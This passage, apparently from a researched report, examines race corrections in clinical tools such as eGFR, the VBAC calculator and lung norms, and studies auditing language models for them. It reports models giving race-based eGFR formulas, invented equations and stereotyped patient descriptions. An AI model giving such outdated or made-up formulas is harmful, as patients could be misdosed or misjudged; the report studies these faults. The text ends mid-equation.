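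Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, tried to separate these cases at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. The transplant system had given the center a list of 274 Black candidates to check. Staff secured credit for 109 of them, totaling 298 years. Another 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in the center's records. The rest included 26 who already had a transplant, 26 who had left the waiting list and nine who had died.

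The missing records support the paper's subtitle, "A Policy Change Is Not Enough". No one knows how much credit the 104 lost, since old results might have shown that they never qualified. The candidates with and without credit did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighborhood deprivation, but with 274 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a navigator to help them request old results from dialysis centers and other clinics.

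The paperwork requirement has an effect like that of the cost-based score. A patient who often saw doctors has more old test results and so a better chance of proving a delay. A patient who had little care may have lost more time but have no results to prove it.

OPTN responded to uneven searches by tightening the rule. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), in force since September 10, 2025, requires each hospital to have a written protocol listing the sources its staff will search, have a process for confirming a candidate's race, and tell every candidate whether they qualify. A remedy for a race correction still has to sort people by race, and the document reports concerns raised during the public comment period that people of mixed background could be left out.

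The Alliance, an organization for organ donation and transplant professionals, warned that the credits gave some patients so much waiting time that they went straight to the top of the list, where they might be offered a kidney before anyone had checked whether they were still fit for surgery. The credits also don't help people who never got onto the list. The nephrologist Pranav Garimella, quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, considers getting onto the list the remaining obstacle, for financial and social reasons that a new equation doesn't address.

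### Chemotherapy, drug trials and kidney donation

A lower eGFR can help a patient qualify for a transplant, but it can also rule out other treatments and drug trials. Oncologists often avoid cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys, when kidney function is below 60, and many drug trials exclude people under a similar limit. The new equation lowered the eGFR of the 48-year-old Black man in the earlier example from 63 to 57, so he may no longer be eligible for cisplatin or these trials.

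With carboplatin, a related drug, the estimate sets the dose directly. Oncologists use the Calvert formula:

$$\text{dose in mg} = \text{target exposure} \times (\text{GFR} + 25)$$

For a target exposure of 5, and assuming he is of average body size, his dose falls from 440 to 410 milligrams. The dose for a non-Black man with the same blood test result rises from 395 to 410. Which dose is better depends on each man's true GFR. The old equation tended to overestimate GFR in Black patients and the new one tends to underestimate it, so the change replaces their risk of getting too much drug with a risk of getting too little. Overdosing may be the worse error if the drug is dangerous, but underdosing may be worse if the cancer is curable.

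Potential kidney donors face a similar problem at higher GFR values. International guidelines treat a GFR of 90 or more as acceptable for donation and leave values from 60 to 89 to the doctor's judgment. Switching to the race-free equation lowers the estimated GFR of a 40-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.1 from well above 90 to 87. US programs must measure a donor's kidney function more directly before surgery, so the estimate alone should not exclude him, but a clinic might turn him away before that measurement. Many Black patients who receive a kidney from a living donor get it from a Black relative, so losing donors would hurt the patients the reform was meant to help.

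These are calculations from the formulas. There is much less evidence about what has happened to patients than there is for the waiting list. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in living-donor transplants among Black candidates, but they were testing the lookback, which changed recipients' waiting times, not how donors were assessed.

Prescribing has also been slow to change. On June 8, 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for a nationwide transition to race-free eGFR in medication decisions, nearly five years after the task force had asked laboratories to switch immediately. One reason is that many drug labels still base doses on the 1976 formula, which has no race term. A pharmacist following such a label may therefore use a different estimate of kidney function from the one on the laboratory report.

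### A calculator that could do without race

The calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean was easier to revise. William Grobman and colleagues published it in 2007, using logistic regression to estimate a woman's probability of success from her characteristics. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and a previous cesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, it gave about 75 percent, or about 60 percent if she was Black or Hispanic. Physicians used such estimates when advising women whether to attempt labor or schedule another cesarean.

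Grobman's group released a version without race or ethnicity in 2021. Its predictors include whether the woman takes medication for chronic high blood pressure. Its C statistic was about 0.75, essentially the same as before.

Without race, the kidney equation had only creatinine, age and sex, while the birth calculator still had a woman's obstetric history and other medical facts, which carry most of the useful information. The kidney equation's prediction also doesn't change a patient's GFR, whereas the birth calculator's prediction can affect the birth. A doctor who expects labor to fail may recommend surgery sooner or advise against trying labor, which makes a vaginal birth less likely. If the lower success rates among Black and Hispanic women partly reflected such decisions, the race terms built those decisions into the predictions for later patients.

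There is still an argument for the old calculator. If Black women still have lower success rates for reasons the new predictors don't capture, the new calculator will overstate their chances, even if its C statistic is the same as the old one's. An unsuccessful labor that ends in a cesarean is riskier than a planned cesarean. A hospital can check for this problem by comparing predicted and actual success rates in each group. It will know each patient's outcome within a day or two of labor, far sooner than it could learn whether a kidney estimate affected someone's health.

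### Coalitions and opponents

Laboratories adopted the new kidney equation quickly. Williams cites figures showing that 30 percent of clinical laboratories reported it by March 2022. By late October, it appeared in 70 percent of recent laboratory reports in a database covering 167 million patients. A few large companies accounted for much of this adoption, since Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp alone handle over 40 percent of US test volume.

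Other tools needed more local effort. New York City's health department launched the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms in 2021, and its member health systems pledged to drop race from at least one tool. In the Philadelphia region, the insurer Independence Blue Cross brought health systems together for a similar purpose. Hospitals still had to decide where to start. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes how a team at University Hospital at Downstate, in Brooklyn, chose a tool. The hospital did not use the birth calculator. The team thought lung-function tests deserved changing but wanted more data on the alternatives. It chose eGFR, partly because so many of the hospital's patients had kidney disease.

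Durham reports that many physicians and hospital systems are fighting to keep race-adjusted tools. David Jones, a coauthor of the 2020 survey, told her that developers had built many of these tools as a progressive effort to serve Black patients well. That history helps explain why some physicians see removal as a loss of personalized care. Williams objects to the procedure, arguing that the task force's push for immediate adoption prevented any debate.

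From 2022, Medicare's quality program rewarded this work by letting physicians earn credit toward higher payments for writing an anti-racism plan. The plan was to include a review of the practice's policies and clinical guidelines, based on the view that race is a social and political construct, not a physiological one. Amber Colville, a Mississippi physician, and several states sued that year. They argued that such a plan was not the kind of clinical improvement Congress had authorized Medicare to reward, and that the incentive encouraged doctors to make decisions based on race. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services withdrew the incentive in its 2026 physician payment rule, published in November 2025.

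The withdrawal removed a reward but did not restore any race correction. OPTN's stricter lookback requirements had taken effect two months earlier, and Schold described the policy as still in place in June 2026.

Some patients have sued over the years before the correction was removed. In April 2023 Anthony Randall, a Black man waiting for a kidney in Los Angeles, filed a proposed class action against Cedars-Sinai, the hospital that had listed him, and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran OPTN under a federal contract. He alleged that the race term had reduced the waiting time credited to Black candidates. UNOS argues that its policy did not specify how hospitals calculated the scores.

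The 2022 notice from OPTN confirms that the old policy on kidney waiting time allowed equations with or without race. But the notice also shows that OPTN had required liver candidates with a rare metabolic disease to have either a measured GFR or an estimate from the original six-variable MDRD formula, which includes a race term, to get extra priority.

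## When should a person's group change the advice?

An auditor needs a view on when advice should differ between groups before calling a difference an error. People who argue over race in medicine hold three broad views. Some want to remove race from clinical tools. Others would keep it wherever it leads to better decisions for the patients concerned. Others would replace it with whatever it stands in for, such as a blood marker, skin tone or exposure to pollution. Working out how a risk estimate should affect a decision helps in comparing these views.

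### The risk at which screening pays off

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to screen a patient who has a probability p of having a disease. If the patient has it, screening brings a benefit B. If not, screening does harm H through cost, discomfort and false alarms. Screening helps on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If the benefit is 49 times the harm, the threshold is 1 in 50, or 2 percent. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) uses that threshold for lung cancer scans and 7.5 percent for prescribing statins to prevent cardiovascular disease. For a patient exactly at the threshold, acting and not acting are equally good on average.

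In an invented population of 10,000 people, one group makes up 80 percent and has a 1 percent risk of a disease. The other group makes up 20 percent and has a 3 percent risk. Doctors screen anyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5 percent. A model that ignores group gives everyone the average risk, 1.4 percent, so doctors screen nobody. A model that uses group gives 1 percent and 3 percent, so doctors screen the 2,000 people at higher risk and find 60 cases. If finding a case is worth 1 unit, a threshold of 1.5 percent implies that each screening has a downside of 0.015 units. Screening the smaller group therefore has a benefit of 60 units and a downside of 30, for a net gain of 30 units that goes entirely to that group.

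### Keeping race where it improves decisions

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, prove that this result is general. They assume a clinician who knows the true risks and wants the best expected outcome for each patient. Let U(t, p) be the expected benefit of treatment t for a patient with risk p. Let pₓ be the risk given everything the clinician knows except race, and pₓz the risk given race (z) as well. Then:

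$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_t U(t, p_{xz})\right] \ge \max_t U(t, p_x)$$

The left side is the average benefit when the clinician picks the best treatment for each racial group. The right side is the average benefit when everyone gets the single treatment that is best overall. Choosing by group can't do worse, because the clinician could still give every group the same treatment. It does better whenever the best treatment differs between groups. In the invented example, the left side is 0.003 units per person and the right side is 0.

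This proof works for any fact that helps predict illness, including race. Manski and colleagues use this point to answer critics who object that race is a social category or doesn't cause disease. Critics also say that using race worsens inequities and offends patients, but Manski (2025) argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that there is little evidence for these claims. He adds that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

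Coarse race labels weaken this argument only somewhat, because a rough predictor can still improve decisions on average, even though it can mislead in individual cases. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, David Jones, the coauthor of the 2020 survey, gives the example of Barack Obama, who identifies as Black but has a white mother and no West African ancestry. Manski accepts that racial categories miss such differences. Jessica Cerdeña of the University of Connecticut objects, more practically, that the proof assumes the clinician can observe a patient's race. A patient's own answer may differ from a clinician's guess, and a risk calculated from one may not apply to the other.

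### How much race adds

The benefit of using race equals the share of patients whose treatment changes times those patients' average gain. Coots and colleagues estimated this benefit for three US risk tools that include race. They made a race-free version of each by averaging its predictions across racial groups. The race-free versions underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. The table gives the gains in the same units as the invented example, where the gain from using group was 30.

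| Disease | People who get the same recommendation either way | Gain from the race-free tool, per 10,000 people | Extra gain from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The extra gains are small because few recommendations changed, and most of the changes involved people near the threshold, who had little to gain or lose. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), by the same researchers, had found the same pattern. The researchers' method assumes that the original tools, which use race, are accurate, so the true gains could be even smaller. They could also be larger if some groups benefit more than others from early treatment. Even small gains add up over millions of people.

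Race can matter much more when a treatment is scarce, because the cutoff then depends on supply and may be far above the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12 percent could get statins, using race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black people.

Yet rationing is also where using race is hardest to defend. *Predictably unequal* contrasts two kinds of decision. A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants the option that suits them best, whereas a candidate for a donor organ gains or loses when a score changes. The expert guidance that Horsfall and colleagues describe makes a similar distinction. When a prediction informs a patient's own choice, the main worry is that it may be less accurate for some groups. When it is used to allocate something scarce, even accurate predictions may lead to an unfair distribution.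 The proof by Manski and colleagues doesn't cover rationing, because it assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect anyone else.

### When the records are wrong

The argument for using race also depends on accurate outcome data. Suppose doctors in the invented example fail to record 60 percent of cases in the smaller group. Its recorded risk then falls from 3 percent to 1.2 percent, below the threshold, so the model that uses group also misses all 60 cases. If more than two-thirds of cases went unrecorded, the model would rank the higher-risk group as the safer one. Manski and colleagues say their proof requires an accurate measure of the patient's health, and they exclude stand-ins like the one in the cost-based score.

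Such gaps in the records are easy to create. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) notes that a dataset may label patients as free of a disease when nobody has tested them for it. Sometimes the outcome a model predicts is itself a doctor's decision, which the model will then repeat, as the old birth calculator may have done. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) compared models trained with and without race to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. It warns that including race may lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups.

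Errors in a model's inputs can instead be a reason to include race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Only 5.9 percent of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4 percent of white participants, although Black participants developed it slightly more often. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of getting the cancer within ten years by 74 percent among white participants but made no difference among Black participants. This is probably because many Black participants with an affected relative did not know about it, so the absence of a reported history was less reassuring.

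A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. When Zink and colleagues added race and let that weight differ between groups, Black participants went from 66.1 to 74.4 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk. This adjustment would direct more screening to Black patients, while critics usually fear the reverse. It barely improved how well the model ranked Black participants by risk (the C statistic rose from 0.608 to 0.611), but it corrected a tendency to underestimate their risk. The study relied on self-reports, so it could not confirm that poor knowledge of family history caused the difference. The results held when the researchers added income, education and insurance to the model.

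An auditor who finds a race term therefore has to ask which data are unreliable. The term can compensate for an input that is less reliable in one group, but if the outcome data are less reliable in that group, it may build the error into the prediction.

### Removing race

Supporters of removing race from clinical algorithms object to more than inaccuracy. Jones argues that when doctors use race, they set a precedent for people to think that race is real, which encourages its use elsewhere in society. Manski and colleagues quote another critic, Briggs, who says that race differs from other predictors because it stands in for a wide range of causes, often more social than biological.

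The decision rule counts only what happens to the patient, so it leaves out harms to society. Nobody has measured those harms, but Coots and colleagues found only small gains from using race. If using race gains 2 units per 10,000 people, even a modest harm outside the clinic could outweigh that gain.

A race term can also affect people other than the one it describes. Vyas and colleagues discuss an index for rating donated kidneys, which in 2020 gave kidneys from Black donors a higher predicted risk of failure. Its developers had found the association but offered no explanation. Black patients are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors, so an index that discourages the use of those kidneys could lengthen their wait. Vyas and colleagues mention a proposal to replace race with a more specific risk factor, such as a donor's variant of the gene APOL1.

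The coarseness of racial labels is one of the main arguments for removing race from a model, but a model that drops race and adds nothing in its place is coarser still, because it treats everyone as a single group. Removing race can also hurt the people it is meant to help, as it does the higher-risk group in the invented example. Horsfall and colleagues report that when American surgeons judged hypothetical lung cancer cases, race-neutral norms cut referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79 to 53 percent.

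Some advocates answer that they don't want to remove race everywhere. In its toolkit, *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, the Digital Medicine Society tells hospitals to replace a tool when there is evidence that it does harm, and it accepts replacements that use race equitably. This reply is reasonable, but it is harder to apply than a general rule because someone has to show for each tool that the replacement is better. *The indispensability of race in medicine* (2023) finds that most documents in the campaign oppose only flawed assumptions about biological race, but warns that the campaign could still become a demand to eliminate every reference to race.

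### Replacing race with what it stands for

Replacing group labels with more direct measurements is the most direct answer to the complaint that the labels are too coarse. Cystatin C and instrument readings of skin tone are the most promising examples so far, because each brings the tool closer to measuring the trait that matters. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) go further and propose that clinical tools account for social and environmental factors, including structural racism.

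Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, tested how well body measurements can replace race in equations that predict normal lung function. They fitted the equations to healthy adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and checked them on a US national survey. The first equation used age, sex and height. They then added sitting height, which reflects trunk length, followed by waist size. Among Black Americans, the average error in predicted lung volume fell from 0.62 to 0.55 and then to 0.47 liters. Adding race to the last equation reduced the error by only 0.9 percent.

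In the British data, however, adding race to the same measurements still reduced the error for Black participants by 40 percent. So body measurements replaced race almost completely in one country but only partly in the other. An equation that used only body measurements would predict badly for many Black people in Britain, which is the harm that defenders of race terms warn about.

Exposure to smoke, dust and polluted air explained almost none of the racial difference, even though household smoke and fine particles were associated with lower lung function. Shah and colleagues suggest that current exposure may be a poor measure of exposure during childhood, when the lungs were growing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace race with an address or a questionnaire. Adjusting for sitting height also has a drawback, because if poor childhood conditions stunted a person's growth, the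 adjusted norm treats part of that damage as normal, as critics said the race-based norms did.

The study also found that coarse labels can make predictions worse. UK Biobank had no Hispanic category, so the models with a race term had to classify Hispanic Americans as "Other". That raised their average error by 36 percent compared with the same models without race. A race term can fail badly when a tool is used in a country with different racial categories.

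Manski and Jones largely agree in principle that better measures should replace race, and they disagree mainly about what doctors should do until then. Manski told The EDU Ledger that better measures of genes and environment would improve predictions. He and Mullahy see the need for race as temporary, though Manski expects that need to last more than ten years and perhaps twenty. Jones doubts that researchers will develop better measures while race is so easy to use.

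### Equal treatment, equal error rates and calibration

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about fairness, because several reasonable standards conflict. One is that patients who are identical except for their group should get identical advice. Another is equal error rates, which means that a tool should miss the same share of ill people in each group and wrongly flag the same share of healthy people. A third is calibration, which means that the tool's risk estimates should match the outcomes in each group, so that 3 percent of the people it rates at 3 percent have the disease. The invented example, with complete records, shows how these standards conflict.

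| | Model that ignores group | Model that uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice for patients identical except for group | Yes | No |
| Estimated risk, larger group (true risk 1%) | 1.4% | 1% |
| Estimated risk, smaller group (true risk 3%) | 1.4% | 3% |
| Cases missed, larger group | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Cases missed, smaller group | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Healthy people screened, larger group | 0 of 7,920 | 0 of 7,920 |
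| Healthy people screened, smaller group | 0 of 1,940 | 1,940 of 1,940 |

The model that ignores group is useless, even though it treats everyone alike and has equal error rates. Only the model that uses group helps people. It is calibrated, but it treats otherwise identical patients differently and has very unequal error rates. An assistant that ignored group here would look perfectly fair to an auditor who only compared its answers across matched cases, so some tests check whether assistants differentiate when they should.

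Better information reduces the conflict but rarely removes it. Suppose a test finds 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people, in both groups. Because the disease is more common in the smaller group, someone in that group who tests positive has a 20 percent chance of having it, compared with about 7 percent in the larger group. An algorithm must therefore either report the wrong risk for at least one group or report different risks for identical results. The conflict disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the test never errs. The 2021 kidney equation involved a similar tradeoff. It gives the same result for identical blood tests, but its bias differs more between groups.

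The same problem arises in policing. Manski credits an early proof to Dominitz's 2003 study of police searches of cars for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, police can't equalize across races both the share of innocent people they detain and the share of guilty people they catch.

Equalizing any of these rates may also do little for patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is 2 percent or higher, UTICalc recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version lowered the estimate for Black children. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted.

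The new version came closer to detecting the same share of infections in Black and other children, and it changed many recommendations. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Yet when Anderson and colleagues modeled the outcomes of each decision, their average value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on the study's scale. The gap in outcomes between the groups fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. With fewer than 300 children, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It also valued each outcome by what insurers or patients would pay, so it did not directly count the discomfort of an unnecessary catheter or the pain of an untreated infection.

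## Looking for race corrections in an assistant: direct questions and model internals

An assistant has no formula for an auditor to read, but two methods can provide similar information. An auditor can ask the assistant how it would calculate kidney function and check the answer for a race term. A researcher with access to the model can also look inside the network for the numbers that represent race.

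### Nine questions from 2023

Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine direct questions, five times each, for a total of 45 answers per model. Four physicians wrote the questions, which covered race-based formulas and false beliefs common among medical trainees, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin. Two physicians read every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

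All four models gave some race-based answers, including on kidney function and lung capacity. When the researchers simply asked how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes included race, and some answers justified it with claims about muscle mass. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. Several answers about kidneys and lungs contained equations the models had made up.

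The answers also varied between runs. The researchers treated any harmful answer as notable, which suits a search for faults but doesn't measure how common they are. If a model gives a race-based answer one time in ten, five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time. An auditor would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Grading such answers takes care. In one run, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10 to 15 percent lower in Black people than in white people of the same age and size. That is about the gap in the old reference equations, so the answer described them fairly. As advice on reading a new test, it had only recently become outdated, because the American Thoracic Society had recommended dropping race-specific equations that year.

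### What later models do

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, two Google models adapted for medicine, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 gave good answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but reviewers still found some of the faults reported in 2023. When they had a preference, health equity experts favored Med-PaLM 2's answers, while physicians favored Med-PaLM's.

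Both models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a good repeat of the nine questions on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how today's assistants would answer them. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* gives some reason for caution. It describes work led by Joshua Docking of Flinders University, in which newer reasoning models wrote cases of patients with common conditions and often stereotyped the patients. But a model that writes stereotyped cases won't necessarily recommend a race correction.

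The most precise follow-up is to infer the formula from a model's answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients, each with an age, sex, creatinine level and race (Black or white). They asked three models for each patient's eGFR and told them to reply with only the number. They then fitted the 2009 kidney equation's structure to the replies, much as its developers had fitted it to measured GFR. This recovers the race multiplier that a model behaves as if it were using, even if the model never states one.

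The table applies the fitted equations to the 48-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 from the earlier example.

| | Race multiplier | His eGFR if white | His eGFR if Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 54 | 63 |
| 2021 equation | None | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 62 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 53 | 54 |

GPT-4's multiplier nearly matches the one in the 2009 equation. Claude's is larger and closer to the 1.212 in the older MDRD equation, so the model may have blended the two formulas. Gemini's is close to 1, so a model can learn from text full of race-corrected formulas without applying the correction.

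Fitting the whole equation also reveals errors that a search for race terms would miss. For a woman and a man with the same creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives the woman an eGFR about 25 percent lower. According to the fitted coefficients, GPT-4 lowered it by only about 9 percent, so it overstated women's kidney function relative to men's by about a fifth. This distortion was larger than the one from its race multiplier.

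The lung results differ from GPT-4's 2023 answers. When Han and colleagues asked for a patient's expected forced vital capacity, GPT-4 gave Black men 0.013 liters less than white men, a negligible amount. For women the gap was 0.162 liters, or about 5 percent of a 3-liter volume. The two studies may not have used the same version of GPT-4. Still, the rule a model gives in an answer can be a poor guide to the numbers it produces.

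The study appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. Its instruction to reply with only a number also kept the models from working through the calculation, which current assistants often do. The method would work just as well on a current model, and it requires only the ability to send the model enough questions.

### Why an answer key needs a date and a country

In 2019, an American examiner would have marked a race-corrected eGFR as correct. By 2022, the same answer was wrong under the current guidance, because the kidney task force had told laboratories to switch to an equation without race. The task force based that guidance on values as well as accuracy.

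Some tests of medical AI still mark answers against outdated formulas. The widely used MedCalc-Bench asks models to work out 55 clinical scores and formulas from patient notes. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) compared all 55 with current guidelines and raised concerns about 16, including four that newer guidance has replaced. One of these four is the MDRD equation, with its race multiplier of 1.212. A model that leaves out the multiplier for a Black patient is marked wrong. That is defensible for testing whether a model can follow a named formula, but a high score doesn't show that the model's advice is current.

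A race term can also go unnoticed when researchers check a model's work. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) prints two faulty programs for the MDRD equation. Its comments note a missing sex coefficient but don't mention the 1.212 multiplier for Black patients, which is correct for that equation but outdated in practice.

The right answer can also depend on the country. After the United States adopted the 2021 kidney equation, European recommendations favored a different one. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (2026) compared both, along with two older equations, in the records of Israel's largest health organization. US and European guidelines also differ on an adjustment for sex. Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and it adds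 a point for being female. According to Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, the 2023 US guideline keeps that point, but the 2024 European guideline drops it. An assistant may therefore be correct to give a woman in Boston and a woman in Berlin different scores.

Models don't reliably keep track of such changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time and the outdated one 15.1 percent. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 medical questions whose answers had changed and found that eight models did better on the older knowledge.

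Guan and colleagues found that model accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping all at once where the training data ended. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text because other documents have had less time to cite it. If so, the 2021 kidney equation would at first have appeared far less often than the older formulas.

### Reciting the new rule and applying the old one

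A model that knows about a revision may still fail to use it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so it didn't have to rely on memory, and asked for the current advice. The strongest of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0 percent of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9 percent.

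Most of that gap is less alarming than it sounds, because an answer could miss full marks by leaving out a qualification, and 91.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were still clinically correct. The paper studied the errors most closely in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, which kept outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers. When the researchers told it to prioritize the new evidence, that figure fell to 4.3 percent, but the share of answers that fully incorporated the change stayed almost the same.

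The type of guideline change may also affect how well a model incorporates it. When a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognized the change 94.5 percent of the time but fully incorporated it only 41.1 percent of the time. When the guideline had simply removed a recommendation, the model incorporated the change 72.0 percent of the time. The switch to the 2021 kidney equation was a replacement, since it changed the other coefficients as well as dropping the race term. But the benchmark covers guidelines in general, and nobody seems to have run the same test on race corrections.

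A language model could plausibly make this mistake with eGFR. A question about whether the calculation should include race resembles recent articles about the reform, so the model is likely to answer as they do. But if someone asks it to calculate eGFR for a Black patient from a creatinine level, the request looks more like the older worked examples, which included race. An auditor should therefore ask for the rule and then, in a separate conversation, for a worked case.

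### Finding race inside a network

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, but each question produces a different set of temporary numbers called activations. Each layer of the network computes a list of thousands of these numbers for each word or word fragment, and the next layer uses them. If the model registers a patient's race, that information has to be somewhere in the activations.

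To find how a model represents race, researchers can collect two sets of texts that differ only in the person's race, average the model's activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that is stronger in texts about one group. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

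To test whether the model uses such a pattern, researchers strengthen it, remove it or replace it with the pattern from another patient's text while the model processes the same question. If the answer changes, the pattern can influence it.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used the replacement method on OLMo-7B, an open model, as it wrote descriptions of patients. Gender was easy to locate. Replacing the activations in a single middle layer consistently changed the patient's gender in the text. Information about race was spread over several words and layers, and the researchers could only partly change the patient's race.

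### A feature that mixes race with violence

The "African-American" feature described earlier comes from *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace's study of two open Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. It predicted a patient's recorded race better than chance, even though only 4.3 percent of the hospital notes mentioned race.

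They then gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one.

The experiment shows that the feature can influence an answer, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A feature that responds to gunshot wounds and fights with police may represent violence as well as race, so strengthening it could suggest belligerence directly. To choose how strongly to boost the feature, the researchers also used a measure that rewarded more "yes" answers, as long as the text stayed readable. Ordinary hospital notes would rarely activate it that strongly.

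The researchers' more realistic tests changed only the race written in a note or case. The largest gap appeared when the 9B model assessed whether pregnant patients were at risk of uterine fibroids. Calling the patient African-American rather than white shifted the answer toward "yes" by about as much as a rise in probability from 50 to 62 percent. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so some defenders of group adjustments might accept that shift. The researchers count it as bias because the task was to find evidence in the patient's own notes. When the question was whether to give pain medication, the 9B model was less likely to favor it if the patient was Black, while the 2B model was more likely to.

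Removing the race features worked much better on a simple task than on the tests with notes and cases. When the 2B model wrote descriptions of patients who abused cocaine, 88 percent of the patients were Black, and removing the main race feature cut that to 46 percent. In the tests with notes and cases, the researchers removed seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger, but the balance between "yes" and "no" moved by less than 3 percent. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

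One explanation is that the models barely used those features for the realistic tasks. Another is that features for illnesses and social circumstances, which the researchers left in place, also carry information about race. Removing those too could damage the model's medical knowledge. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about clinical AI in general, that historically biased data can still influence a model after developers remove race.

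### An edit that worked on résumés

Editing a model's activations was more successful in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, using résumés with names that suggested different races or genders. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favor of Black and female applicants.

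The researchers found directions for race and gender by subtracting averages, using a separate set of artificial texts. They then edited the activations in every layer as the model read each résumé. For one direction, the edit is:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

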